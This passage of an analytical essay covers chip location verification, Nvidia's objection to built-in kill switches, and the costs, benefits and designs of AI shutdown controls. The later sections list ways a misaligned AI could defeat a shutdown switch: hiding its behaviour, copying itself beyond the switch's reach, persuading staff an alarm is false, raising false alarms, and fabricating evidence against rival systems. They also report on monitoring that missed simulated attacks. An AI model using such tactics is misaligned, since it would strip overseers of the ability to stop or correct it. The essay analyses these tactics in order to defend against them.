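3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature with the chip's public key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

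No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the distance. If the round trip takes time $t$ and $c$ is the speed of light, then the distance $d$ satisfies

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. Light in glass fibre travels at roughly two-thirds of that speed, so the likely limit is nearer 400 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

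A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply but can't make it seem closer. Sending the signal through a relay in Singapore doesn't help, because the message still has to travel to China and back. A reply that takes 25 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,750 km. That range includes much of China, but a chip in a nearby data centre could also reply this slowly if the network is congested. The regulator would then need several measurements, more landmark servers or an inspection.

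The chip's private key is the weak point. A smuggler who extracted it could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore, and that computer would pass every location check while the chip ran in China. The checks therefore need tamper-resistant hardware, as Ozzie's design for unlocking phones does. But a failure is less serious here, because extracting a key hides only one chip and gives the smuggler no power over anyone else's.

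The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a working prototype of the technique, which a small team of software engineers built on Nvidia's H100 chip in a few weeks. TechSpot quotes a former engineer, Tim Fist, who expects timing to place a chip in the right country but not at an exact address. That is precise enough for most export controls, though less useful near a border.

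### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025, Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that built-in controls able to disable chips remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would reduce trust in American technology. It compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia said its chips are used in air traffic radar and medical scanners. It cited Clipper as a historical lesson, saying the chip had flaws that could let malicious parties "tamper with the software".

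Nvidia's account of Clipper is inaccurate, because Blaze's attack gave outsiders no way into anyone's calls. But its main point is sound and doesn't depend on Clipper. An attacker who took control of a remote switch built into millions of chips could do great damage.

It does not apply to the Chip Security Act, however. A location check only measures distance. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* replies that timing a signal needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, and that the bill doesn't require them. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a draft of the bill excluded consumer hardware and banned any feature that could weaken security or disable a chip without due process.

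Nvidia has reason to worry about where such a law could lead. Reuters reported that an early plan by Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who backs the bill, would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. The draft that CSIS described postponed decisions about throttling chips until after a study. Congress could later add a power to disable chips, but it would have to pass or approve a new measure, which opponents could fight on its merits.

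Nvidia also has money at stake. Transformer observes that distrust among overseas customers could reduce its market share, whether a control locates chips or disables them. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. Nvidia would therefore have a reason to oppose location checks even if they were perfectly safe, though this doesn't make the security argument wrong.

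The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him otherwise, and he recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". His account comes from an interview in MIT Technology Review, relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

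Nvidia's own products make Foster's account easy to believe. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* explains that the company has developed software that estimates which country a chip is in from the chip's proof of identity and the delay in its messages. Nvidia says the software only reads data and cannot disable anything, according to a CNBC report that Vietnam Star reposted. The software was optional at first, but Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia will make tracking compulsory for certain foreign customers. Nvidia evidently thinks a location check can be safe, so whatever remains of the objection is about who requires the tracking and who sees the results.

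### Locating, stopping, and reading or changing

"Backdoor" and "kill switch" often serve as names for any built-in control. It is more useful to ask what an intruder gains from each power:

| Power | What an intruder could do | Would victims notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Locate | Map data centres, or make a chip seem to be missing | Perhaps never, but the direct harm is small |
| Stop | Shut down services or demand a ransom | At once |
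| Read or change | Steal a model, spy on users, alter the model's behaviour | Perhaps never, and the harm could be very large |

A map of data centres would interest a foreign military or a competitor. A false report that a customer's chips had moved to China might also lead Nvidia or the government to cut off an innocent company. Both are reasons to guard the landmark servers, but either would do far less harm than the theft of an escrow key.

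The power to stop is mainly useful for sabotage. Someone who shut down an AI system that a hospital uses to read scans could delay treatment but would learn nothing about the patients. The third power is the closest to exceptional access and is worse in one respect, because an intruder could secretly alter a model that millions of people trust.

Location reporting is hard to keep separate from remote shutdown. A location check may run in firmware, the software built into a chip, and firmware needs updates. Anyone who controls the update channel can replace a program that reports a chip's location with one that disables the chip. Nvidia already has to guard its update channel, so a location check would not necessarily create this danger. But a law that forced customers to accept frequent updates would make the channel more valuable to an attacker.

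The Kill Switch Act also mixes powers, because a company must examine what its customers do in order to recognise and suspend a "use pattern" that the government has identified as risky. AI companies can generally do this already, but the bill would make it harder to offer a service in which the company can't see what its customers do.

### When a shutdown control is worth having

Let $p$ be the chance in a given year that somebody needs to stop an AI system, $s$ the added chance that the control succeeds in stopping it, and $L$ the harm this averts. Let $q$ be the yearly chance that somebody triggers the control wrongly, through an attack, a mistake or abuse of power, and $D$ the damage from that. The control is worth having if

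$$p \times s \times L > q \times D$$

Anthropic switched off two models in June though no law required it to maintain a shutdown switch, so a mandate's added benefit is limited to cases where a company would otherwise have failed or refused to act.

Consider first a switch that an AI company keeps for a single model. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the model must be stopped, the switch adds 30 percentage points to the chance of success, and stopping it averts $100 billion of harm. There is a 1% chance of a wrongful shutdown, which would cost $5 billion, about as much as the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies. In millions of dollars,

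$$0.02 \times 0.30 \times 100{,}000 = 600 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.01 \times 5{,}000 = 50$$

The switch is worth twelve times what it costs. Now consider a remote switch in every AI chip. It adds only 5 percentage points, because it matters only when the company's own controls have failed. A wrongful shutdown would stop many companies' data centres at once and cost perhaps $50 billion:

$$0.02 \times 0.05 \times 100{,}000 = 100 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.01 \times 50{,}000 = 500$$

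With these numbers, this switch would do five times as much harm as good. The numbers are all invented, but they would have to be very different for the second control to do more good than harm, and its supporters should explain which numbers would justify it.

A misaligned AI can change both sides of the comparison. It can lower $s$ by hiding its behaviour, copying itself to computers that the switch doesn't reach, or persuading staff that an alarm is false. A switch is also useless if nobody knows when to press it, and automated monitoring can miss attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test in which Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight of the 40 every time.

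The AI can also raise $q$. It might trigger the switch on a rival system or on the AI that monitors it, or fabricate evidence that another company has lost control of its model so that the government shuts that model down. According to Axios, OpenAI's responders have to pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That is a good default against a dangerous agent, but an AI could use it to disable a defensive system just by raising a false alarm that responders fail to identify in that time.

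Suppose these tactics cut the added chance of success for the company's switch from 30% to 3% and raise the chance of a wrongful shutdown from 1% to 5%:

| Control | Expected yearly benefit | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own switch | $600 million | $50 million |
| Remote switch in every chip | $100 million | $500 million |
| Company's own switch, against a misaligned AI | $60 million | $250 million |

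The same switch now does more harm than good. Its benefits would equal its harms if it still added 12.5 percentage points, so making it hard to evade is very valuable. This is also why a successful drill is weak evidence, because the relevant value of $s$ is the chance of stopping an AI that needs to be stopped, and such an AI is the most likely to resist.

Someone who fears human extinction would set $L$ far above $100 billion, and with a large enough $L$, even a tiny positive $s$ justifies almost any control. But a bad control could make $s$ negative, and then a higher $L$ makes the control worse. For example, operators might neglect other precautions because they rely on a switch that the AI has secretly disabled, or the AI might use the switch to turn off the system that would have caught it.

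### Designs that limit abuse

A local control works only for someone on site, such as an operator who can cut the power to a data centre by hand. A remote intruder cannot use it, and neither can an AI that has taken over the network, unless the AI persuades the operator. Requiring someone to be on site lowers the chance of wrongful shutdown more than any software would.

The drawback is that a powerful AI may run in many places. As Axios puts it, "There's no single plug to pull." If operators at 20 sites each have a 95% chance of acting within the hour, the chance that all of them do is

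$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

Local controls therefore suit a system at one or two sites much better than one spread around the world.

Requiring several approvers, or threshold authorisation, sounds as though it must slow down an emergency response. It need not. Suppose three officials can each be reached in time with a probability of 90%, and an attacker has a 2% chance each year of compromising any one of them, independently of the others:

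| Rule | Chance of approval in time | Yearly chance of a false approval |
|---|---|---|
| One named official | 90% | 2% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.12% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0008% |

Requiring two of three officials to agree is better on both counts than relying on one, because the third can stand in if another is unavailable. The Kill Switch Act instead gives the decision to one department, which must consult two other officials but does not need their consent. Congress could improve the bill with a small amendment requiring at least one of them to agree. The benefit would shrink if all three relied on the same AI system to assess the evidence.

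In the third design, a chip stops unless somebody keeps giving it permission to run. Axios reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed such an "operating license" in 2024. Slashdot describes a similar proposal from that year, in which a regulator would periodically renew each chip's licence, and a chip without a valid one would stop or slow down.

This control doesn't rely on a shutdown message that a misaligned AI could block. To defeat it, the AI would have to forge renewals or break the chip's protection. An attacker who stole the signing key could keep unlicensed chips running but couldn't use the key to shut down other people's chips.

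Somebody who blocked the licence renewals could stop the chips. The designers warned that criminals might target the mechanism, and an ordinary failure at the regulator could have the same effect as an attack. The risk depends on how long a licence lasts. If a licence lasts 30 days and chips renew it 10 days before it expires, the renewal system can fail for up to 10 days without stopping any chips. But a chip may run for another 30 days after the regulator decides to stop it. A one-day licence would stop that chip within a day, but a day-long failure of the renewal system would stop every other chip too.

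Periodic renewal is therefore a poor way to shut down an AI system in an emergency, since the July attack on Hugging Face lasted only a few days. It is better suited to smuggled chips, where a month's delay does little harm. For emergencies, a company's own shutdown switch with a manual backup at each site is more promising, and it requires no remote control in the chip.
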